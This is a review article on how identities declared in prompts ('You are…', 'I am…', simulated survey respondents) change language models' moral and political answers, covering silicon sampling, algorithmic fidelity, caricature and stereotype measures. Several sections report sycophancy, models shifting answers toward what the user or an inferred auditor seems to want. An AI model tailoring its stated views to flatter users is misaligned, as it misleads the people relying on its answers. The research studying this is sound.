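# How declared identities in prompts affect a language model's values and reasoning

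## What it means to declare an identity in a prompt, and how the effect is measured

A declared identity is a statement in a prompt that a language model, its user or an imagined survey respondent belongs to a religious, political or demographic group. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it continues. Developers declare identities to give a chatbot a character. Users mention their faith or politics in passing, or enter them in a profile that the chatbot receives with every question. Social scientists use declared identities to build artificial survey samples, a method they call silicon sampling. In each case, the identity can change the model's answer to a moral question, and researchers disagree about why.

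### Three forms of declared identity

The identity can attach to the model, to the user, or to a third person whose answer the model has to supply. Take the question whether the state should allow assisted dying:

- Model-side identity: "You are a conservative Catholic. Should the state allow assisted dying?"
- User-side identity: "I am a conservative Catholic. Should the state allow assisted dying?"
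- Simulated respondent: "Think of a conservative Catholic. How would this person answer a survey question on assisted dying?"

These prompts set the model different tasks. "You are" instructs the model to play a part, while "I am" contains no instruction. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the effect of "I am" into steps: the model has to hold a stereotype of the user's group, infer from it what the user thinks about the question, and then shift its own answer that way. If any step fails, the answer doesn't change. When the model simulates a respondent, its own view doesn't matter, and the researcher can ask in two ways. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, in which the model answers as one member of the group after another and the researcher adds up the answers, from estimation,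 in which the model directly states what share of the group would choose each option.

A prompt's grammar is not enough to identify its form, since many researchers simulate respondents with a plain "You are". In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and sorted their prompts into nine types. The prompts addressed the model directly, described someone in the third person, or imitated an interview in which the respondent had already stated a gender or race. They named the group in ordinary words ("a Hispanic woman"), in the style of a form, or only through a surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and surnames produced less stereotyped self-descriptions than direct labels did, so the wording matters even when the identity is the same.

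The evidence is mixed on whether it matters in practice if the identity belongs to the model or to the user. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) put 418 statements from German voting-advice questionnaires to six commercial models, the newest from 2024, and introduced either the model or the user as a party's leader in parliament. The answers hardly differed between the two phrasings. But users rarely claim to lead a parliamentary group, and a model may well treat such a claim as an invitation to role-play.

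Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, tested three newer models with professional roles such as finance chief and environmental campaigner, given either to the model ("You are") or to the user ("I am"). They scored each model's environmental attitudes from 0 to 10 on two axes, emotional concern and considered judgment. GPT-5.2 moved 1.28 points from its default under "You are" and 0.74 under "I am". Grok 4.1 also moved more under "You are" (2.03 against 1.63), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved less (1.68 against 1.93). For GPT-5.2, the average positions under the two phrasings were only 0.10 apart, even though the roles moved it about two fifths less under "I am". Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the average position can stay nearly the same when the individual shifts shrink.

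Fu and colleagues gave five models an ideological persona and also told them who the user was. The persona changed the models' starting positions but had limited effect on the further shift that the user's identity caused. This result fits better with the persona and the user's identity affecting the model through partly separate routes than through a single one.

### Why a few words at the front change the answer

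A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It learns these probabilities from a vast body of human writing during pre-training, and a model with no further training is called a base model. Words at the start of a text change what is likely to come later. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this effect through learned characters, called personas. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model needs some representation of each character's goals. To continue a forum thread, it needs some representation of the people arguing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the statistical reason that models learn personas. A speaker's values persist from one document to the next, so a model that infers who is speaking can predict the text better.

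In probabilities, and somewhat idealised, this comes to:

P(answer | identity, question) = Σ P(answer | speaker, question) × P(speaker | identity, question)

The sum runs over all the speakers the model can represent. Writing "You are a conservative Catholic" changes only the last factor, the weight on each speaker. The answers will resemble the real group's if the weight falls on as wide a range of speakers as the group contains, but not if it falls on a few stereotypes, even though the model has learned from plenty of text by real conservative Catholics.

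In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the replies they want become more probable. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one persona, the Assistant, in a model that can still produce the others. Measurements inside models fit that picture so far. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked internal patterns that correspond to four character traits. In one model, these patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and adding them to the finished assistant was still largely effective at steering its behaviour.

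Post-training makes the model readier to play a role on request, more helpful, and more restrained on contested subjects. Helpfulness can become sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to think. Batzner and colleagues saw the restraint when they scored models' agreement with German parties. Their usual method gave half a point when either the model or the party, but not both, answered "Neutral". When they counted only exact matches, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement scores fell by 36 to 40 percentage points, against 15 to 18 for GPT-4o, because Claude so often declined to take a side.

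Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that when a post-trained model has to answer as a Republican, it may be performing a "second-order simulation", in which it simulates the Assistant playing the Republican. Simulating the Republican through the Assistant could make the answers less varied. They leave open the possibility that post-training instead makes all output less varied, for reasons unrelated to personas.

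### Questionnaires, dilemmas and surveys

Most tests of moral values in this field are based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The standard instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 30 items in two halves. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* quotes "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" as an item for care and "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" as one for fairness. In the other half, respondents rate how much they agree with statements, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" for purity. All ratings run from 0 to 5, and the score for a foundation is the average of its items' ratings.

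The questionnaire is useful for studying declared identities because liberals and conservatives are known to answer it differently. Across the four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues note several replications of this finding but also list the questionnaire's faults. Items meant to measure the same foundation often correlate weakly, especially outside rich Western countries, and raw scores from Iran and the United States are not directly comparable. Their revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. A model simulating a non-Western group may therefore fail to match its scores partly because the questionnaire measures that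 group badly.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the questionnaire to 15 models under 100 persona descriptions, each introduced by the words "You are roleplaying as the following persona". They asked one item at a time and repeated every question ten times. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the average rating across personas, averaged over the 30 items. It ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Robustness is the inverse of the variation in ratings when a model answers the same question repeatedly under the same persona. A highly robust model in this sense answers consistently within each persona but may still give completely different moral ratings from one persona to another. Across the 15 models, susceptibility and robustness had practically no correlation (−0.03).

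A questionnaire of this kind asks people to theorise about their own morality, and liberals and conservatives appear to differ more in those answers than in their judgments of concrete wrongs. Researchers can get closer to such judgments by using dilemmas, in which they describe a case where two considerations conflict and ask for a judgment, either as a rating or in free text. Fu and colleagues used 450 political dilemmas, each paired with a short factual event and evidence for both sides. A panel of three language models scored every reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Two of the three were also among the thirteen models being tested, so they scored their own replies too. The event stays the same when the identity changes, so subtracting the score without an identity isolates the identity's effect. The three judges agreed closely on where models stood without an identity (rank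 correlations of at least 0.91) but less closely on how far an identity moved them (at least 0.62), so small shifts measured this way deserve some caution.

Surveys provide answers from thousands of real members of the group, which the other two methods usually lack. Researchers can then compare the model's distribution of answers with the group's, say 20% "strongly agree", 40% "agree", and so on. They get the model's distribution by sampling many replies, reading off the probability it gives to each answer option, or asking it for percentages.

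### Four quantities

The size of the shift is the difference between the model's answer when the prompt declares an identity and its default answer when the prompt declares none. The default is less neutral than it looks. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. In 75% of cases with no identity in the prompt, the models named the option that Democrats prefer. When asked to describe this person, they mostly gave a researcher, pollster or academic. Telling them that an academic was asking barely changed their answers.

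Direction is which way the answer moves. In the same experiment, the preamble "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" shifted answers to the right about eight times as much as its progressive counterpart shifted them to the left. Averaging the two shifts would hide this difference. Part of the difference arises because the models had less room to move left, since they started out closer to Democrats on 70 to 77% of the most partisan questions.

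Measuring how close a model's answers are to the real group's requires a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It ignores the order of the options. If every real respondent strongly agrees, a model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both score 1. Wasserstein distance measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match, so it penalises the second model more. Using total variation, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that one post-trained model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, missed real American opinion by 0.185 when it estimated percentages and by 0.427 when it played the respondents. Spreading the answers evenly over all the options would have missed by 0.271, so the model's estimates reflected information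 about the groups that its role-played answers did not.

Spread is the amount of disagreement within the simulated group. A common measure is entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers divide evenly. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at picking the majority view, but its distributions were further from the human distributions than random answers were. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the question. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, post-trained models did worse as real people disagreed more, and base models did better.

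### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 60% of Party A's voters and 30% of Party B's voters support a measure, and that three models each give 55% support by default. These numbers are invented.

| | Party A | Party B | Gap between parties | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 60% | 30% | 30 points | |
| Caricature | 85% | 10% | 75 points | 22.5 points |
| Inertia | 56% | 54% | 2 points | 14 points |
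| Flattening | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0 points |

The caricaturing model gets both directions right but overshoots, making the parties two and a half times as far apart as they are. The inert model's answers barely change from its default, yet its average error is smaller. In a test of Party A alone, it would look accurate, only four points off, because its default happens to be close to Party A's true figure.

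The flattening model can miss differences within a party even though it looks perfect in the table. Suppose half of Party A's voters are over fifty and 75% of them support the measure, while only 45% of the younger half do. The model gives 60% for both a retired Party A voter and a student who votes for the party. Its total spread and entropy are correct, but its answers don't vary with age as real voters' answers do. Only a test that varies age, region or some other detail within the party can reveal this.

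Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how much six American groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, differed on economic questions in models' answers. Three base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their human size, and the post-trained versions roughly doubled them.

### Four views of the effect

One view is that naming a group makes the model draw on what it has learned from the writing of the group's real members, including how they differ among themselves. A second is that the model produces a caricature, which exaggerates the group's distinguishing traits and leaves out its internal disagreements. A third is that the model keeps its own values under any identity and changes mostly its vocabulary and emphasis. The last is that the model uses the identity to guess what the user wants to hear, and adapts.

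Comparing a model's answers with real surveys can distinguish knowledge, caricature and inertia, because each would produce different gaps between groups. This comparison reveals little about adaptation to the user, since a model could flatter people accurately or crudely. A better test of adaptation is to ask the same question with the same identity, stated once as "I am" and once as "You are". Researchers need other evidence to establish whether an identity changes the steps by which a model reaches a judgment or only the judgment itself. They also need it to establish whether the network represents the identity internally, whether the answer depends on that representation, and how much real people's moral answers change when somebody reminds them of who they are.

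## The view that the prompt calls up what the model has learned about real groups

A language model's training text includes conservative Catholics arguing with liberal Catholics, with atheists and with each other. Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which a model prompted with a group's profile reproduces that group's real pattern of answers, including disagreements within the group. A model can do this without convictions of its own if its training text records well enough how different people talk and the prompt picks out the right people.

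### GPT-3's artificial voters

Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University introduced the idea in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote a short first-person text, called a backstory, for each of thousands of participants in large American surveys, using recorded details such as race, age, party and church attendance. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, then continued each backstory with an opinion or vote, which gave every participant a simulated counterpart.

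Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria of fidelity:

- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out from an answer what sort of person the backstory described (backward continuity).
- The answer follows naturally from the backstory (forward continuity).
- Background, attitudes and behaviour are related to each other in the model's answers as they are in human answers (pattern correspondence).

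A writer of believable stereotypes could meet all of these except pattern correspondence, which takes real knowledge of how traits go together.

GPT-3's predictions of how respondents had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections correlated with their reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94, although its training text ended before the 2020 election. Most votes are easy to predict from a backstory that includes the person's party and ideology, so the better evidence is that demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour were related in much the same way in the artificial sample as in the human one. Argyle and colleagues concluded that, for American politics, researchers could use such samples to explore hypotheses before paying for a human survey.

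Interviews were harder for the model to simulate. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the criteria to open-ended answers about changing behaviour, such as exercising more. The model's answers were consistent with the backstories but added little to them. Most of the human participants talked about retirement, and some said it had suddenly changed how active they were. The simulated participants never mentioned it, even when their age and illnesses made retirement easy to infer. A model that had learned a lot about this group should have been able to make that inference.

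### Moral language and moral judgment

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, provided early evidence that a declared identity also changes a model's moral language. Each prompt described one of 3,000 situations, named a liberal or conservative identity, and stated whether the action was moral or immoral, leaving the model to supply only the reasons. Simmons then used three published dictionaries to count the words associated with each of five moral foundations. Across four models, this gave 60 comparisons between liberal and conservative prompts. In 49 of them, the difference was in the same direction as in people, with liberals using more language about care and fairness and conservatives using more about loyalty, authority and purity. The differences in the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

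The prompt had already fixed the verdict, so this result concerns the model's justifications, not its judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as evidence that models lack a stable moral framework. That may be right, but the result doesn't count against fidelity, because a model that simulates liberals and conservatives well has to change its moral language from one to the other.

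The changes can also carry over to behaviour. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), models prompted to put care first donated 39% less than models prompted to put loyalty first, though few people would have expected the care prompt to lead to smaller donations.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) left the models free to reach different verdicts. They took 131 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only cases in which human raters had split evenly between blaming the narrator and blaming the others. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B judged the conflicts under 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They rated each conflict from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame).

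Ideology and personality affected the judgments most consistently, while social class had no significant effect. "Libertarian-left" personas blamed the narrator least and "authoritarian-right" personas most. When Liu and colleagues scored the moral foundations behind the answers, conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal personas gave more to care and fairness, as real conservatives and liberals do.

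However, the prompts partly explain several of these findings. Liu and colleagues told the models that their judgment should reflect "every" aspect of the persona, which encourages them to use each detail. The four ideologies combined left or right with libertarian or authoritarian, and no persona was labelled simply "conservative". A model needs little knowledge of real authoritarians to infer from the label that they value authority. The personality descriptions also overlapped with ideology. The description of a highly open person included the words "your views are liberal", while a person low in openness would "tend to be conservative" and lack intellect. Some of the apparent effect of personality may therefore be an effect of politics.

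The personas changed how much GPT-4o blamed the narrator, but no group, on average, blamed the other people instead. Its average was 2.86 with no persona and lower for every persona group. Just reversing the order of the two options moved Llama 4 Maverick's average from 2.71 to 3.05, so small differences between its personas mean little.

Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often. A language model rated how much each persona appealed to emotion. At the start of the debates, the two left-wing ideologies scored 3.22 and 3.13, while the two right-wing ones scored 2.81 and 2.84. Liu and colleagues relate these styles to psychological research on real liberals and conservatives, but they had no human debaries and no human judgments broken down by group. Their study can therefore show that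 the differences between personas run in the expected direction, but not that they are as large as the differences between real people.

### Comparisons with real liberals and conservatives

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of moral statements with those of four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna). The models used a six-point scale. The human ratings came from 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives in research on moral foundations published in 2009. The models answered with no assigned identity, from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, or as one of 28 people with short biographies, such as John Davidson, a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa.

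With a plain label, simulated liberals differed from real liberals by an average of less than 0.3 points on every foundation. Simulated conservatives scored 0.4 to 0.8 points too high on all five. The table gives the gap between liberals and conservatives, calculated from the average differences that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report. Positive numbers mean that conservatives gave higher ratings.

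| Foundation | Real people | Models with a label | Models with a biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | +0.29 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +2.57 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Care | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.28 |

With labels, the models got the direction of the difference right on four foundations but missed the difference on care. Biographies led them to get all five directions right, which supports the view, but also made the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity more than twice as large as in people. Simulated conservatives with biographies scored about 1.4 points higher than real ones on both authority and purity. These errors had a Cohen's d of 2.64 for authority and 2.30 for purity. Cohen's d measures a difference relative to the spread of the answers, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

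The human benchmark is imperfect because the participants were volunteers, liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one, and American politics has changed since 2009. The models also agreed with nearly every statement, and even with no identity in the prompt, their ratings were higher than those of both human groups on all five foundations. This may reflect a tendency to agree with statements more than a moral outlook. But a shared tendency to agree would raise the ratings of both simulated groups, so it could not by itself widen the gap between them.

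*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a much larger human sample on a narrower problem. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. About 460,000 participants also answered questions about themselves. Kim and colleagues gave 10,000 of these dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model under seven pairs of opposite personas, such as "You are a conservative person" and "You are a progressive person".

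For each persona they measured nine preferences, among them sparing the young over the old and people of higher social status over those of lower. Each preference runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for indifference. The distance between two opposite personas, a and b, is

D = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

A distance of zero means that both personas make the same choices on average. Four of the seven pairs came out as follows:

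| Pair | Real people | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Very religious and non-religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Real people's answers to these dilemmas differ most by age, but changing the age in the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4o's answers. Changing the politics made about four times as much difference as it does among real people, whose answers barely differ by politics. Much of that difference was over social status, since GPT-4o favoured people of higher status when answering as a conservative and people of lower status when answering as a progressive. No human group reversed the general preference on any of the nine dimensions.

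Kim and colleagues also measured how far each simulated group was from its real counterpart. With no persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 from people in general. With a conservative persona it was 0.90 from real conservatives, and with a progressive persona it was 1.16 from real progressives, so declaring a political identity made the fit worse. The GPT-3.5 results are better evidence of fidelity, because the model was 1.02 from people in general with no persona, and 13 of its 14 personas were closer than that to their human groups.

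### How little of the evidence concerns religion

Among these studies of moral judgment, only Kim and colleagues tested religion directly, using a pair of religious personas. Simmons varied only politics, and Liu and colleagues' six dimensions did not include religion. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues included religion in their biographies, but always together with other traits. Their typical liberals were often agnostic, young and urban, and their typical conservatives were often Protestant, older and rural, so the effect of religion can't be separated from that of the other traits in their results.

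Even Kim and colleagues' test provides only weak evidence. "Very religious" doesn't specify a faith, and a devout Quaker and a devout Salafi might disagree about a good deal. The human comparison has the same weakness, because participants had only placed themselves on a scale from non-religious to religious. Dilemmas about driverless cars are also an odd choice for studying religious morality, because they don't touch on sex, marriage, worship or the end of life. Real believers and non-believers answered them almost identically, so there was very little difference for a model to reproduce.

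All three models exaggerated what difference there was. Llama 2's figure is nearly worthless because the model gave valid answers to only 6% of the dilemmas when answering as a religious person. GPT-4o answered 90% of them. With the non-religious persona, it was closer to real non-religious people (0.81) than its default was to people in general, but with the religious persona it was further from very religious people (0.96). GPT-3.5 did better with either persona than by default. The results on religion come from one pair of personas, one wording and models that are now old, and a religious identity helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4o. They don't show how well a model represents a conservative Catholic's views on assisted dying.

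### Why the right direction is not enough

In most of the successes so far, researchers know from earlier work that two groups differ in a certain direction, and the model's answers differ in that direction too. But an accurate stereotype would also produce this result. One of the best-known findings in political psychology is that conservatives care about authority and liberals about fairness, and journalists and bloggers have repeated it for years. A model could have learned it from a textbook, or from liberals complaining about conservatives, without drawing on anything that conservatives wrote about themselves.

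The Moral Machine results look more like this kind of second-hand knowledge. People often make public claims about how conservatives and progressives differ, but much less often about how the old and the young would steer a driverless car. GPT-4o's answers differed sharply between the political groups and hardly at all between the age groups, which is the reverse of the pattern in real people. This doesn't prove that the model relied on stereotypes, since it may have applied accurate knowledge of political differences to a setting where they don't matter.

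A fairer test would use questions where the stereotype of a group differs from the truth, because a model that has learned only outsiders' beliefs about the group will answer with the stereotype.

### Life stories in place of labels

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, based such a test on how American partisans misjudge each other. They call the tie between a model and a persona deep if the model answers as a member of the group would, and shallow if it answers as outsiders imagine a member would. The two answers are the same on many survey questions, but they differ when a Republican describes Republicans or guesses what Democrats think of them. Real partisans rate their own side far more favorably than the other side rates it, overestimate the other side's willingness to break democratic rules, and exaggerate how extreme the other side's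 opinions of both parties are.

Kang and colleagues argue that a label alone is not enough to make a model answer as a member of a group. They draw on the psychologist Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity, in which people make sense of themselves through an evolving story of their lives. Given only a label, the model has to fill in the rest of the person, probably with typical details. A long story supplies an upbringing, a job and a few turning points, which narrow the range of possible speakers to a particular person. Using thousands of different stories can then restore the group's variety.

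Kang and colleagues had base models produce the stories. The model answered open-ended questions from an oral-history project one at a time, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. A second model removed answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into web code and other stray text, which left about 40,000 interviews. The researchers then gave each invented person a demographic survey and matched these people to the human participants in three published studies.

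In one of the studies, Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's members and its opponents rate it. Among real people, the gap was 1.63 points for the Democrats and 1.61 for the Republicans. Given only a list of demographic answers, the base model Mistral-Small produced gaps of 0.05 and 0.12, so its simulated members and opponents rated each party almost the same. With the long interviews, the gaps rose to 1.02 and 1.07. The Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human ones fell from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans.

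Length did not always make the difference, since shorter life stories, produced with an earlier method, had already brought Mistral-Small to 1.00 and 1.01. In a larger model, Mixtral-8x22B, the short stories had little effect on the gap, while the long ones doubled it. Using another of the studies, Kang and colleagues varied one factor at a time in Mistral-Small and found that more stories, longer stories and more consistent stories each improved the match with human answers. Filtering out inconsistent answers reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

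The hardest questions asked partisans how the other side would rate each party. People overestimated how extreme the other side's ratings were, but Llama 3.1 70B, given labels, had partisans underestimate this. With interviews, the model got the direction right. Qwen2-72B made the overestimate too large. Its Republican gap was 4.45 points with a list of demographic answers and 2.72 with interviews, compared with 1.18 in people. On willingness to break democratic rules, a one-paragraph biography worked nearly as well as an interview for Qwen2-72B.

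These results are the best evidence for the view. The models invented the interviews, so whatever made the answers more accurate must already have been in the models. Greater variety among the simulated people cannot fully explain the results, because variety alone would not push the two parties further apart. Repetition could also explain the results, though. Someone who talks about their life for 2,000 words may reveal their politics many times, and a base model may respond more to a repeated cue than to a single line. The effect of length fits both explanations.

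Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' biographies made the overall fit with human data worse, which seems to suggest that detail hurts. But those biographies were only a few sentences long, and the researchers had deliberately built them from the traits most typical of each side. A model that responds to such a list by portraying a very typical conservative is roughly following the prompt. Kang and colleagues instead let base models make up the lives of their invented people. Detail probably helps when it makes a person less typical and hurts when it makes them more typical.

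### The defenders' reply

Researchers who believe in algorithmic fidelity acknowledge the failures. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, including Argyle, argue in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025) that mixed results are to be expected when researchers use different models, prompts and standards of success. They emphasize post-training, in which developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless. A harmless assistant avoids the prejudiced or misinformed things that real people say, but social scientists need that material to study those people. Post-training also reduces the variety of the model's answers and loosens the link between its probabilities and the text it learned from.

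Kang and colleagues' results with GPT-4o fit this account. They used a more elaborate method for this model, in which simulated experts first wrote reflections on each persona and GPT-4o then reasoned before answering. The hostility gaps, at 1.26 and 1.49 points, were close to the human ones. But relative to the spread of answers within each party, the gaps had a Cohen's d of about 3.7, compared with 2.2 in people. The simulated partisans' average answers were about right, but their answers varied far too little within each party. Since both the method and the model had changed, post-training may not be the only cause.

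Lyman and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models and found neither kind better for every purpose. Base models reflect a wider range of views but are worse at taking on a persona when asked. Post-trained models take on personas readily but sometimes refuse to answer. They advise testing a model on the particular task before trusting it. They also point to later successes, including one in which simulated respondents reproduced 84% of the observed partisan differences in attitudes to COVID-19.

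This is a reasonable reply to the charge that models know only stereotypes. A model may give a stereotyped answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the prompt failed to bring it out, and Kang and colleagues showed that a better prompt can get more from the same model. But the reply also makes the view hard to refute, since a defender can blame any failure on the prompt or on post-training. Following Lyman and colleagues' advice to test first makes this harder to do, if researchers decide beforehand what counts as failure.

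The reply helps less with the identities that most users declare, because a social scientist can choose a base model and write thousands of life stories, while someone who tells a chatbot "I am a conservative Catholic" gives a post-trained model a single label. The experiments closest to this situation are by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. In both, the models' answers partly reflected how conservatives differ from liberals but were badly wrong about the size of the differences.

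## The view that it calls up a caricature

On the caricature view, naming a group in a prompt typically exaggerates how it differs from other groups, as happens with simulated liberals and conservatives. In the training text, a label such as "conservative Catholic" mostly predicts the traits that set conservative Catholics apart, so the model reproduces those traits and leaves out the others a real person would have. The simulated respondents in a silicon sample built this way would be stereotypes of their groups.

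Researchers use the word "caricature" for three separate faults. Suppose a model answers a question about assisted dying as a thousand conservative Catholics:

- It may make them more opposed than real conservative Catholics are (exaggeration).
- It may give nearly all of them the same answer (flattening).
- It may give them the reasons that a secular columnist would attribute to them, and not the ones they would give themselves (misportrayal).

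Any of these can occur without the others. A thousand identical Catholics could match the real group's average exactly, and a varied crowd could still consist of a columnist's idea of Catholics. (A partisan persona may also ignore evidence in its prompt, but that is a fault of reasoning, not of portrayal.)

### Exaggeration

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) was an early attempt to measure caricature. It defines a caricature as a text that is distinguishable from what an unspecified person would write on the same topic, which it calls individuation, and that also exaggerates the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic.

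To test both conditions, they had GPT-4 write 100 texts for each of three prompts. With a nonbinary persona and the topic of computers, the prompts would be:

1. A nonbinary person comments on computers (the target).
2. A person comments on computers (the default persona).
3. A nonbinary person comments, with no topic given (the default topic).

Individuation was measured with a classifier trained to tell texts generated with the target identity from those generated with the default persona. Chance accuracy is 50%, so accuracy reliably above that means the identity changed the text.

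For exaggeration, they found the words that distinguish the default-topic texts from the default-persona texts, and converted both sets of words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Subtracting the average of one set from the average of the other gives a direction that runs from the topic to the persona. They then measured how closely each group of texts aligns with this direction, using cosine similarity (cos), and rescaled the result:

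exaggeration = [cos(target) − cos(default persona)] / [cos(default topic) − cos(default persona)]

A score of 0 means the nonbinary persona's text is as much about computers as anyone else's, and a score of 1 means it is as much about being nonbinary as it would be with no mention of computers.

The classifier could distinguish all the personas from the default. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. This makes sense, because a broad topic leaves the model little to write about except the identity.

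However, the method uses no human data. If real nonbinary people do bring up their identity when they discuss computers, a high score would reflect an accurate portrayal. The method also misses stereotypes that show up when the topic is absent. GPT-4, simulating a woman, wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner, yet simulations of women had some of the lowest caricature scores.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, did compare models with people. They asked six models where the Republican and Democratic parties stand on ten questions from a long-running American election survey, and compared the replies with the opinions of each party's supporters. Their measure comes from economic research on stereotypes, which treats a stereotype as an inflated version of a real difference:

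predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If real Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and real Democrats 3 (invented numbers), a γ of 0.5 means the model predicts 6 for Republicans. The models' average γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, while people who guessed the parties' positions averaged 0.44. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, γ was lower, between 0.02 and 0.90 for five of the models and −0.33 for the small Llama 3 8B.

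So models seem to exaggerate party differences more than people do, at least on policy. But the question was about the party, while the answers were compared with its supporters' own opinions. A party's platform can be more extreme than its voters' views, and the models may have known the platforms better than the human guessers did. The experiment also measured what the models associate with the parties without having them play partisans, so it is only indirect evidence of how they would behave under a declared identity.

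### Speaking as outsiders imagine the group

According to the argument for misportrayal, a model that receives an identity label may draw on what outsiders say about the group, because people often write without stating their identity. A blind man who reviews a toaster online, for example, seldom mentions that he is blind. The words "a blind man" appear mostly in texts about blind people, and sighted people write many of those.

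Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions from each identity's perspective, 100 times per question. Wang and colleagues removed explicit identity words from all the answers and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to the outsiders' imitations. Of their six measures of closeness, two compared wording, two compared embeddings, and two compared positions on a five-point scale.

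One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, this result mostly disappeared for White people (15 of 48) but remained for nonbinary people (32 of 48) and people with impaired vision (27 of 48). GPT-4, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". When the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, identity made so little difference to anyone's answers that there were no substantial group differences for the models to misportray.

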